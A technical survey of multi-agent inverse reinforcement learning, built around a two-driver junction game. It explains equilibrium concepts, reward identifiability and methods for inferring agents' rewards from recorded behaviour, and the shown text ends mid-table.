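# Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning: alternating between solving for policies and fitting rewards

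## What is inferred, from what, and the concepts needed

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that someone assigns to each thing that can happen, and uses an algorithm to look for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the multi-agent version of inverse reinforcement learning, several agents act at the same time in a shared environment. Each has its own reward, and what makes sense for one depends on what the others are doing.

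In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, for example, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) used video recordings of four junctions in Washington, D.C., to infer drivers' priorities. The recordings give every vehicle's position ten times a second, but they don't show how much a driver minds arriving late, braking hard or cutting close to another car. So the researchers gave each driver a cost function (a reward with the sign flipped) with ten unknown parameters: weights on things like holding a speed, accelerating gently and leaving a gap, plus a preferred speed and a delay in noticing other cars. For each trial setting of these parameters, they computed how the drivers would move if each planned around the rest, compared the computed positions with the recorded ones, and changed the parameters. The final model reproduced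 the tracks of 819 vehicles with a mean position error of 1.00 m. Khakpour and colleagues call this calibration and use the name "inverse reinforcement learning" only for a rival model they test against, but their method has the same structure as multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an inner step solves the game and an outer step adjusts the parameters.

### A junction as a game

Most of the vocabulary fits into a much smaller junction. Drivers A and B approach an uncontrolled crossing from perpendicular roads, and each can wait or go, a case that Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, study in a traffic simulator. Some invented payoffs, A's first, will do for illustration:

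| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| A goes | 2, 0 | −8, −8 |

A *Markov game* adds states and time to such a table, which is the special case with one state and one step. The game has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, a reward $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for each agent, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the Washington data, the state would hold the positions, headings and speeds of all the cars, and everyone's steering and braking together would determine the next state. In the inverse problem, the observer knows or can estimate every part of the game except the rewards.

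A *policy* $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. A driver who waits nine times out of ten when another car is close has $\pi(\text{wait} \mid \text{car close}) = 0.9$. The *return* is the discounted total that an agent can expect when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

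With $\gamma = 0.9$, clearing the junction ten steps from now is worth about 35% of clearing it at once.

The *demonstrations* are a set of trajectories $\mathcal{D} = \{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_M\}$ with $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, where each $a_t$ contains the actions of all the agents. Each trajectory records one crossing, from approach to exit, and contains no rewards.

Now suppose B's policy is fixed. From A's seat B is then part of the road, like a barrier that goes up and down at random, and A faces an ordinary one-agent decision problem. This is the *induced single-agent problem*, and Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by averaging the other agents out of both the transitions and the reward:

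$$P^{\pi_{-i}}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s), \qquad R^{\pi_{-i}}(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i}}[R_i(s, a)].$$

The subscript $-i$ means "everyone except $i$". If B goes half the time, A's expected reward for going is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 - \tfrac12 \cdot 8 = -3$.

A *best response* is an optimal policy for that induced problem, $\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$. Against a B who goes half the time, A's best response is to wait, since 0 beats −3. When every agent's policy is a best response to the others', the policies form a *Nash equilibrium*:

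$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

The junction example has three equilibria: A goes and B waits, B goes and A waits, or each goes with probability 1/5. In the third, going earns an expected $0.8 \cdot 2 - 0.2 \cdot 8 = 0$, the same as waiting.

Computed or recorded behaviour is rarely an exact equilibrium, so researchers measure how far off it is with the *Nash gap*:

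$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi)\Big].$$

If both drivers wait, either could gain 2 by going alone, so the gap is 2; if both go, it is 8. Fu and colleagues call the same quantity regret and write the difference with the opposite sign. Khakpour and colleagues use a relative version, dividing each driver's possible gain by the size of that driver's cost. They compute it by holding the other cars' plans fixed and searching for a lower-cost plan for the remaining car.

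People do not always take the best action, and a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE) allows for that. Each agent chooses better actions more often:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, Q_i^{\pi}(s, a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\big(\lambda\, Q_i^{\pi}(s, a_i')\big)}.$$

Here $Q_i^{\pi}(s, a_i)$ is the return that agent $i$ expects after taking $a_i$, averaged over what the others may do, and $\lambda$ is the rationality parameter. At $\lambda = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the agent's choice approaches a best response. With $\lambda = 1$ the junction has a QRE in which each driver goes about 29% of the time. It also has two asymmetric QREs, in which one driver goes 88% of the time and the other almost never, so softening the choice does not by itself determine who goes first. The averaging in $Q$ also affects the outcome. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues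 contrast the QRE with a process in which each driver reacts, by the same exponential rule, to what the other actually did last time. That process has a single long-run pattern, which differs from the QRE.

### Inferring one agent's reward

The single-agent problem came first. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, supposed that the observer sees an optimal policy, and began by describing every reward that would make it optimal. Take a reward that depends only on the state, and label the actions so that the policy picks $a_1$ everywhere. The value of each state under the policy is then $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $P_{a_1}$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $a_1$. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. What remains is that $a_1$ must lead, on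 average, to next states at least as good as any other action would:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

These inequalities are linear in $R$, so a standard linear program can search the set of rewards that satisfy them. But they don't identify a unique reward. $R = 0$ and every other constant reward satisfy them, because all policies are equally good under a constant reward. As a heuristic, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and then there may be no nontrivial reward for which their behaviour is strictly optimal.

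Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both difficulties by making the behaviour probabilistic. They wrote the reward of a path $\zeta$ as $\theta^\top f_\zeta$, where $f_\zeta$ counts the path's features (miles of motorway, number of left turns) and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. Many distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. Among these they took the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the counts require. With deterministic transitions it has the form

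$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta'}}.$$

Fitting $\theta$ then becomes maximum likelihood. The log-probability of one demonstrated path is $\theta^\top f_\zeta - \log Z(\theta)$, and the gradient of $\log Z$ is the feature count that the model itself expects. Averaged over the demonstrations, this gives

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

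or demonstrated features minus expected features. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 80% of trips, and the only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road. At $\theta = 0$ the model predicts 50%, the gradient is 0.3, and the weight goes up. It stops at $\theta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, where the model also predicts 80%.

The second term of the gradient takes more computation because it requires knowing how an agent with the current weights would behave. Ziebart and colleagues computed it with a backward pass over the road network to get action probabilities and a forward pass to get expected visits to each road. They ran this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with over 300,000 road segments as states. On withheld trips, the predicted route shared 78.79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.38% for a model that always predicts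 the fastest route.

Applying the exponential to whole paths can give different probabilities from applying it to single actions. If two of three equally good routes share their first turn, the path version gives each route a probability of one third. A version that weighs each action by the value of its best continuation gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the other two. The QRE formula above applies the exponential to single actions.

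### What one agent's behaviour leaves open

Some changes to a reward do not affect behaviour, so even unlimited data cannot reveal them. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every return, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This fails when episodes can end early, because a positive constant then rewards the driver for taking longer. Multiplying the reward by a positive number keeps the same policies optimal. Under an exponential choice rule, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so the demonstrations determine only the product of $\lambda$ and the reward.

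Reward shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward by

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ against $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and so on, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends on the agent's starting state and not on its actions. For example, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the far side of the junction. A driver rewarded only for getting across and a driver also rewarded a little for every metre of progress then drive identically. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that any other transformation, apart from positive rescaling, may fail to preserve them without further assumptions about the environment. In a particular environment, more changes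 to the reward can leave the optimal policies unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents with maximum-entropy policies, observing behaviour under the same reward but two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. All such results depend on an assumption about how reward determines behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats this as a separate difficulty, because every method needs such an assumption and the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour is very complex.

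### The alternating procedure

Ziebart's gradient already contains the loop. Predict the behaviour under the current weights, compare it with the demonstrations, adjust, and predict again. With several agents the outline is:

```
guess reward parameters θ = (θ_1, ..., θ_N), one set per agent
repeat until π matches the demonstrations closely enough:
    π ← the policies agents would follow under rewards R_θ     (forward problem)
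    θ ← θ changed so that π moves closer to the demonstrations (reward update)
```

Fu and colleagues present alternating between a game solver and reward learning as the standard approach. Both steps can be implemented in many ways. Khakpour and colleagues, for example, update the rewards with a Bayesian optimiser, which uses no gradients. It builds a statistical estimate of how the error depends on the parameters and tries promising values. It adjusts one driver's parameters at a time, holding the rest fixed, and re-solves the whole game for each setting it tries. With 28 settings per driver in each of two sweeps, that means solving 56 games per driver, and nearly all the computing goes into this forward problem of solving the game.

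### What changes with several agents

With one agent, the forward problem is to find the best policy. With several, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the solver has to look for an equilibrium. A simpler approach is to treat the other agents as part of the environment. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use finance to explain when this is reasonable. In a market with very many traders, individual moves roughly cancel and any one trader can model the rest as noise, but in a market with a few dominant traders, each has to consider what the others will do. Khakpour and colleagues measured the difference on the Washington data by building a variant of their model in which each driver reacts to fixed predictions of the others. In cross-validation the full game was more accurate by 0.33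 m, a reliable but small gain given that its own error on 96 held-out vehicles was 7.42 m when it had only their routes. Most of the accuracy there comes from describing driving well, and modelling the strategic interaction adds a little.

The same rewards can also support several equilibria. In the toy junction, the payoffs do not determine whether A or B goes first, so a guess at the rewards does not imply a single behaviour to compare with the data. Lin and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear how to write down a likelihood. Song and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, say that most single-agent imitation methods do not carry over because there can be multiple equilibria and because each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn. In practice, something outside the rewards has to select the equilibrium. Khakpour and colleagues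 start every solve with each car driving towards its destination as if alone, and the solver settles into some equilibrium reachable from that starting point.

The situations the data cover also limit what can be inferred. Suppose A always goes and B always waits. B's behaviour shows that B would rather wait than crash, but not how much B would enjoy going first. A never gave B the chance, so the 2 in the table could be 200. What one agent's behaviour reveals depends on what the other agents let happen, and this is one way in which having several agents compounds the ambiguity of the single-agent case, as *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from social behaviour, notes. For example, among 55 recorded drivers who had crossing traffic to deal with, the weight on avoiding predicted conflicts could not be identified for 71%, mostly because few of them ever came close enough to a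 conflict for it to matter.

### Reproducing, explaining, predicting

People want different things from an inferred reward, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at another.

The least demanding aim is to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed for one agent that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. Adversarial imitation methods such as Song and colleagues' go further and learn the policies directly.

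Explaining the behaviour means finding the rewards that produced it, up to harmless changes such as an added constant. In the earlier example where B always waits, a reward of 1 for waiting and 0 for going reproduces the record perfectly, but it is the wrong reward, since B actually waits because A is coming.

The difference matters when predicting what the agents will do with new partners or under new rules. If this B meets a driver who yields, the false reward implies that B will sit at an empty junction forever, while the real B drives off. More generally, Fu and colleagues found that rewards learned without further care tended to produce undesirable behaviour in games with players other than those in training. Khakpour and colleagues also met this problem when their calibrated drivers, which tracked the recordings to within about a metre, collided in 43% of simulated conflicts tighter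 than any on video. The weights that govern such conflicts were among those the recordings had not determined. The collisions stopped only after the researchers set those weights from safety and comfort targets and stiffened the barrier that keeps cars from touching.

### The first methods

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) introduced the problem under that name. Its agents were four traffic signals, and a central controller chose their actions to maximise a weighted sum of their rewards, so the agents had no conflict to resolve among themselves. The paper warns that learning each agent's reward separately can fail, because what is optimal for one may be bad for another. It still does something close to this, solving one linear program per signal, because each signal had 81 states and the four together had about 40 million. Lin and colleagues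 later described the work as leaving out interaction between the agents.

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) introduced strategic behaviour, in games played once and without states. It replaced optimality with regret, the amount a player could gain by switching actions. Since the true payoffs are unknown, it required the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the demonstrated behaviour under every payoff function linear in the known features. Among the distributions that met this requirement, it chose the one with maximum entropy. Players could coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light, which makes the solution a correlated equilibrium, a looser notion than Nash, and makes the optimisation convex. The paper already distinguished predicting play in the observed game from predicting play in a new game with the same features.

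Lin and colleagues recount that in 2012 Reddy and three co-authors inferred rewards in games with states one agent at a time, assuming that all the agents played a Nash equilibrium and that no agent's reward depended on the others' actions. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) instead studied two-player games with states in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of such a game gives the players the same values, so it matters much less which equilibrium is compared with the data. A companion paper, *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014), judged the learned rewards by how well a player played when guided by them.

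General games lack that convenience. In 2018 Lin and colleagues handled five kinds of two-player solution, including full cooperation and the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and wrote a separate method for each. None of the five methods alternates between solving for policies and fitting rewards, because the observer starts with the agents' policies and looks for rewards that satisfy the conditions for the given kind of solution. Lin and colleagues argue that the players' actions do not reveal which kind of solution they were following, so the observer must also know this in advance.

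## Choosing a model of how the demonstrators behave

If the players' actions do not reveal which kind of solution they were following, someone has to choose one before the loop can run. The choice fixes what the forward step computes, and it can change the predictions a great deal even when the rewards stay the same. For the junction payoffs, taking λ = 1 wherever λ applies:

| Model | Exactly one driver goes | Both wait | Both go |
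|---|---|---|---|
| Team maximising the sum of the payoffs | 94% | 6% | almost never |
| Nash equilibrium, A goes first | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/5 | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Correlated equilibrium with a traffic light | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| QRE, both drivers alike | 41% | 50% | 8% |

A wrong model of behaviour leads to wrong rewards. Suppose A and B take turns by following a light that the cameras missed, so each goes half the time and they never collide. An observer who assumes that the drivers choose independently must conclude that going and waiting are equally attractive to each of them, which is only possible if a crash is exactly as bad as a clear run is good. The fitted model would also predict a crash in a quarter of all encounters.

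### One objective for the whole team

The simplest assumption is that all the agents maximise the same reward, as if one planner chose the joint action. This removes the strategic part of the problem and leaves single-agent inverse reinforcement learning with a very large action space. Ziebart's method then applies directly. In a one-step game, the joint action $a$ has probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda R(a))$.

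One model treats the demonstrators as a team that chooses a joint action, and makes a mistake less likely the more it reduces the team's reward. The computation grows quickly because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Seven drivers with four routes each have $4^7 = 16{,}384$ joint actions.

Assuming that the demonstrators act together to maximize a shared reward suits a central controller or a well-drilled crew. It doesn't suit rivals. If driver B waits at a junction only to avoid a crash, reward inference under this assumption would attribute the waiting partly to concern for driver A's journey. The assumption can also fail when demonstrators do share a goal, because two drivers who both want the junction to clear quickly can still end up waiting for each other.

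### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium assumes that each agent correctly anticipates how the others behave. It has no λ to set, but it makes no allowance for mistakes. If the model has A going and B waiting, a single recorded encounter in which both waited has probability zero, and therefore so does the whole data set. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reject the Nash equilibrium because methods built on it may be unable to handle demonstrators who are irrational or have limited computing power. A common fix is to accept any behaviour with a small enough Nash gap, though this only limits how much the agents may lose and doesn't specify which mistakes they are likely to make.

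Nash equilibria can also be hard to compute. A linear program finds one in a one-step game between two players with exactly opposed interests. But Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) point out in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that finding even one equilibrium is computationally intractable in general-sum Markov games, where interests are partly opposed and partly shared. Fu and colleagues add that it is hard to tell whether a candidate reward is right without listing all the equilibria it produces. The Nash assumption is most plausible for software agents that have trained to convergence in a small or strictly competitive game.

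### Correlated equilibrium and matching regrets

A correlated equilibrium drops the requirement that agents choose independently. It is a distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions from which a signal recommends an action to each agent, such that nobody gains by replacing a recommended action $x$ with another action $y$:

$$\sum_{a:\,a_i = x} \sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(y, a_{-i}) - u_i(x, a_{-i})\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i, x, y,$$

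where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff. A traffic light that turns green for A or B at random satisfies this. A driver with a red light knows that the other is going, so disobeying would turn 0 into −8, and a driver with a green light would give up 2 by waiting. Each can expect a payoff of 1, compared with 0 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise. The inequalities are linear in $\sigma$, so when the payoffs are known a linear program can find a solution. There need not be a physical signal either, since players who adjust to their own past regrets can end up with correlated play.

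Waugh and colleagues built their inverse method on this idea. They write payoffs as $u_i(a) = w^\top \phi_i(a)$, with known features $\phi_i$ and unknown weights $w$. Take a deviation $f$, such as "A goes whenever the light says wait". It changes the features by

$$r_f(a) = \phi_i(f(a)) - \phi_i(a),$$

and the regret for not deviating is $w^\top r_f$, averaged over play. The requirement from the previous section, that the prediction have no more regret than the demonstrations under any $w$, looks like infinitely many conditions. Waugh and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to a finite set of linear ones: the average $r_f$ in the prediction must be a weighted average of the $r_f$ vectors in the demonstrations. They call the resulting region the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope. A stricter option, *regret matching*, makes the prediction's average $r_f$ equal to the demonstrated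 one for each deviation separately.

In the junction example, regret matching recovers the turn-taking exactly, even though the observer doesn't know that the drivers were following a traffic light. Let the features be "got through" and "crashed". If A went on every red light, it would crash in half of all encounters and never gain a clear run, so the average $r_f$ is (0, 0.5). To match the first number, the prediction must never have both drivers waiting, and to match the second, it must have B going alone half the time. The opposite deviation, waiting on green, determines the remaining probabilities in the same way.

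The maximum-entropy distribution that satisfies the constraints has the form

$$\hat\sigma(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_f \theta_f^\top r_f(a)\Big).$$

The gradient for fitting the $\theta_f$ compares demonstrated with predicted regrets, much as Ziebart's compares features. The forward step only has to normalise an exponential instead of solving for an equilibrium, although the sum still runs over all joint actions unless the game has structure to exploit, such as agents who interact only with a few neighbours. The method returns a vector $\theta_f$ for every deviation, not a single reward for every agent, so it is better suited to predicting behaviour than to explaining it.

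If the demonstrators could gain at most ε by deviating under their true payoffs, players following the predicted behavior could also gain at most ε by deviating. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of deviations and features. In a simulated routing game with seven drivers, the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while counting outcomes needed about 10,000 to become more accurate than the method. Counting eventually did better because the simulated drivers had chosen the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and regrets alone cannot capture that preference. Matching each player's average payoff features as well would preserve it.

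The evidence from real behaviour is positive but more modest. Waugh and colleagues predicted when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties, using 2,205 quarterly observations. Compared with a baseline that ignored county features, prediction error was 6.3% lower with their method, 4.3% lower with single-agent inverse control and 2.6% lower with logistic regression. All three methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the whole advantage came from predicting which one would. In a laboratory game about entering a market, logistic regression did better when data were scarce and the inputs included summaries of past play.

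### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose independently but noisily. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* as a fixed point in which players respond noisily to expected payoffs and expect the others to do the same. They proved that one always exists and fitted the model to laboratory data by maximum likelihood. Every action has positive probability, so no single mistake can rule out a reward, and mistakes are rarer the more expected payoff they lose. These properties appeal to people who model human demonstrators. *EvoQRE* (2026), for example, uses the Markov-game version to model drivers of limited rationality in traffic simulations.

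How far is a QRE from a Nash equilibrium? Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, give a formula for the Nash gap. With $H$ for entropy, and the same λ for everyone, it is

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_i \Big[\max_{a_i} \ln \pi_i(a_i) + H(\pi_i)\Big].$$

In the junction's symmetric QRE at λ = 1, this comes to 0.29 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26, because each driver goes 29% of the time even though going loses 0.9 on average.

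Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions about the noise, a QRE can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any one-step game. The exponential form is therefore an important restriction. In the inverse problem, however, the rewards can also be chosen to fit the behaviour, so even with exponential noise, setting $R_i(a_i) = \ln \pi_i(a_i)/\lambda$ reproduces any independent behaviour in which every action sometimes occurs. A good fit to a single one-step game is therefore no evidence that the agents play a QRE. Such evidence requires restricting the reward or predicting play in a second game.

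A QRE is also defined only implicitly, as the solution to a set of equations, which makes the likelihood awkward to write down. Yu and colleagues instead use a related concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, in which agents take turns responding to one another's actual actions.

### When is a QRE unique?

If the game had only one QRE for every guess at the rewards, multiple equilibria would not be a problem. Freihaut and Ramponi state that entropy regularisation guarantees this in general-sum games. Regularising means adding $H(\pi_i)/\lambda$ to each agent's payoff, and in a one-step game the Nash equilibria of the modified game are exactly the QREs of the original. For uniqueness, they cite a paper by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove. But *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* proves uniqueness only for networks of pairwise games in which all the payoffs,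 after suitable rescaling, add up to zero.

The reason for this restriction is visible in a short proof, which *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives for a similar class. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both QREs, and let $v_i(p)$ list the expected payoffs of agent $i$'s actions when the others play $p$. Take logarithms of the QRE formula for each, subtract, multiply by $p_i - q_i$ and add up over the agents:

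$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_i \big[D(p_i \| q_i) + D(q_i \| p_i)\big] = \sum_i \big\langle p_i - q_i,\; v_i(p) - v_i(q) \big\rangle.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's payoff matrix is the negative of the other's, so the two terms on the right cancel. The left side must then be zero, so $p = q$ for every finite λ. These QREs are also easy to compute because each is the solution of a convex-concave program, as *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) notes. If the game has a finite number of steps, the argument extends backwards from the last step, because the unique QRE at that step fixes the continuation values, which again sum to zero.

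In a general-sum game the right side can be positive. A large λ shrinks the left side, and then two different QREs can satisfy the equation. A small λ rules this out. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, shows that the QRE is unique whenever

$$\lambda\,\|W\| < 2,$$

where $W$ describes how strongly changes in the agents' policies alter the payoff differences between actions. The condition covers two-player games, and larger ones in which payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions. It also guarantees that repeated soft responses converge to the QRE from any starting point. Older arguments needed a limit of 1. Wang's constant cannot be improved in general, because in a simple two-action example a single equilibrium splits into three as soon as the product passes 2.

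For the junction, $\|W\|$ is 5. When B switches from waiting to going, A's gain from going falls by 10, from 2 to −8, and projecting onto valid changes in probability halves this. Uniqueness is therefore guaranteed for λ below 0.4, and solving the equations numerically shows that it holds up to about 0.44. But at λ = 0.4 each driver goes 35% of the time, and they crash in one encounter out of eight. Real drivers crash far less often, so the uniqueness guarantee is no use for modelling competent demonstrators in this game.

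Games other than the junction can also have more than one QRE. *On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games*, a 2023 study of large populations, proves that the equilibrium is always unique with enough noise, but that with little noise each strict Nash equilibrium has its own stable noisy equilibrium nearby. In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt, two players each get 3 for hunting stag together, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. At λ = 4, the game has one QRE in which each player hunts stag about 3% of the time and another in which each almost always does.

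Adding agents does not necessarily shrink the safe range for λ. Hussain and colleagues found conditions that depend on how many neighbours each agent has and how strongly they affect its payoff, not on the total number of agents. Their conditions are stricter for the junction, requiring λ below about 0.12. In games with many steps, the payoffs in the formula are whole returns, which can be $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large as a single reward, so the safe range for λ shrinks accordingly.

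Some of the confusion about uniqueness may come from a different result of McKelvey and Palfrey's. In almost every game, one branch of QREs starts at random play and leads to a single Nash equilibrium as λ grows. The observer can use this branch to select a QRE, but other QREs may exist, and real agents may be playing one of those instead.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

All of these models assume that the agents' behaviour has settled. Records that begin when the agents first meet may instead show them still learning what works. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses such records to infer a payoff rule, such as a platform's secret bonus scheme, that assigns every agent a payoff for each joint action. It infers this one common rule, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, rather than a separate private reward for each agent.

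Their model gives each agent a running score for every action. After each round, the agent updates the scores with what each of its actions *would* have earned against the others' actual choices, and then chooses noisily:

$$Q_i^{\text{new}}(a_i) = Q_i(a_i) + \alpha\big[u_i^\theta(a_i, a_{-i}) - Q_i(a_i)\big], \qquad \pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\exp\big(\lambda Q_i^{\text{new}}(a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\big(\lambda Q_i^{\text{new}}(a_i')\big)} + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A_i|}.$$

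Here α is the learning rate, ε is the probability of choosing an action at random, and $|A_i|$ is the number of actions open to agent $i$. For a candidate payoff rule, DIML runs these updates along the recorded actions, computes the probability of each next action, and adjusts θ by gradient descent to make the recorded actions more likely. The forward step simulates learning, so it doesn't have to find an equilibrium. In each round, it evaluates the payoff rule once for each action of each agent.

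Two drivers begin with all scores at zero, α = 0.1, λ = 1 and ε = 0. If B goes on the first day, A's score for going becomes −0.8 and A goes the next day with probability 31%. If B waits, the score becomes 0.2 and the probability is 55%. A's reactions give information about both the −8 and the 2. Once the pair has settled into A going and B waiting, B's behaviour gives no information about the 2, as the previous section described.

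An and Du prove what such data can determine in a simplified setting where an agent responds directly to the others' current actions. The choice probabilities then fix all payoff differences between the agent's own actions:

$$u_i(a, a_{-i}) - u_i(a', a_{-i}) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{P(a \mid a_{-i})}{P(a' \mid a_{-i})}.$$

If A goes 88% of the time when B waits, and λ = 1, then going must be worth 2 more to A than waiting. If λ is unknown, we can recover only the ratios between such differences in value.

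In simulations with four agents, five actions and a random neural network as the payoff rule, DIML recovered the payoff differences more accurately than a table with a free entry for every joint action. With 40 to 300 agents, the errors in payoff differences were still very small, but predictions of joint behaviour worsened as the groups grew. For tolls and subsidies, fitting a formula of the correct form was even more accurate, with almost no error.

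All these agents learned by the rule that DIML assumes, though possibly with different settings. When An and Du gave the method wrong settings, such as an incorrect λ, its predictions of behaviour under changed learning parameters became very poor in every environment they tried. This is a serious limitation for human data, because nobody knows people's learning rule in advance. The method also needs agents that explore enough to produce a variety of situations.

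### What form the reward takes

The observer also has to decide what the reward may depend on. A reward $R_i(s, a_i)$ that depends only on the agent's own action has one value per action in each state, while a reward $R_i(s, a)$ that depends on the joint action has one for every combination of actions. With four agents and five actions each, that is 625 values per state instead of 5, and the observer can infer only their averages over the other agents' actions from behaviour.

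Freihaut and Ramponi therefore consider a compromise for two players, $R(s, a, b) = R(s, a) + R(s, b)$, which has a separate term for each player's action. This makes the inference easier but cannot represent the junction as a one-step game. A's gain from going would have to be the same whatever B does, but it is 2 if B waits and −8 if B goes. In a game with several steps, a simpler reward can be enough if the next state records the crash and the reward penalises that state.

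Agents can share a reward function without being a team. Waugh and colleagues use the same weights for all the players but give each player its own features. For example, every driver dislikes their own delay but not other drivers' delays. Sharing weights pools the data, which helps when there are few records per agent, but it hides real differences between agents. For the hotel chains, they also tied the regret parameters together, which they acknowledge wrongly treats the firms as identical given the county's characteristics.

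A linear reward has few parameters and its weights are easy to interpret, but someone has to supply the right features. A neural reward can represent combinations of features that nobody anticipated, but it needs more data and can fit the same behaviour in more ways. DIML's results on tolls and subsidies suggest using a known formula where there is one.

Sometimes one agent's reward is already known. If A is an automated car, its engineers may have written down its cost function. The loop should then keep A's reward fixed and update only B's, but the forward step should still solve for both policies, since B reacts to A. In a zero-sum game, knowing one player's reward gives the other's.

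### Matching models to situations

The table gives a starting point, and two simple checks on the data can help. One is whether behaviour changes over time. The other is whether the agents' actions are correlated within the same state, which independent policies cannot explain. Correlation does not prove that there was a signal, because pooling pairs in which A always goes first with pairs in which B always does also produces it.

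| Situation | Model to try first | What the forward step computes | Treatment of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller or closely coordinated team | Shared objective with exponential choice | One policy over joint actions | Rarer when they cost the team more |
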